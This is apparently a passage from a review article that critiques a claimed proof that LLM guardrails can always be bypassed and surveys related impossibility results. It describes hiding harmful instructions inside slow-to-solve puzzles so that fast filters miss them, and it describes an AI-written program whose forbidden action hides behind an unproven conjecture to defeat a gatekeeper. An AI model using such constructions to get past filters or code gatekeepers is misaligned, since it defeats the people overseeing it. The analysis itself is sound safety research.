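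3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some blocked prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found one, and output that prompt.
4. Such a program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed amount of code. For large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the statement it has just found a proof of. No checker can therefore prove the statement.

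The steps work if the checker proves only true statements, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from them. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and the policy blocks that prompt by definition. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because Chaitin's theorem applies to it too and no prompt gets through.

The argument treats "harmful" and "blocked" as the same thing, but a bypass is a harmful prompt that the guardrail fails to block. This is already a problem in the first step, because if added text makes a filter miss a harmful prompt, the longer prompt doesn't belong to the set of blocked prompts.

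Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker proves the statement, but the theorem's conclusion also requires the statement to be true.

Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and planning to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, because the record of broken defenses is reason enough to follow it. Even a valid proof that a bypass exists wouldn't show how long it takes to find, which an evaluator needs to know.

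*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs adversarial prompts by hiding harmful instructions in a puzzle that takes a long time to solve. Under a cryptographic assumption, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The result applies to a specially constructed model and doesn't rule out filters that use as much computation as the model.

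*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also builds on Chaitin's theorem, but concludes only that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, reaches a similar result for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. A gatekeeper that refuses everything it can't certify never admits an unsafe program, but it also turns away some safe ones.
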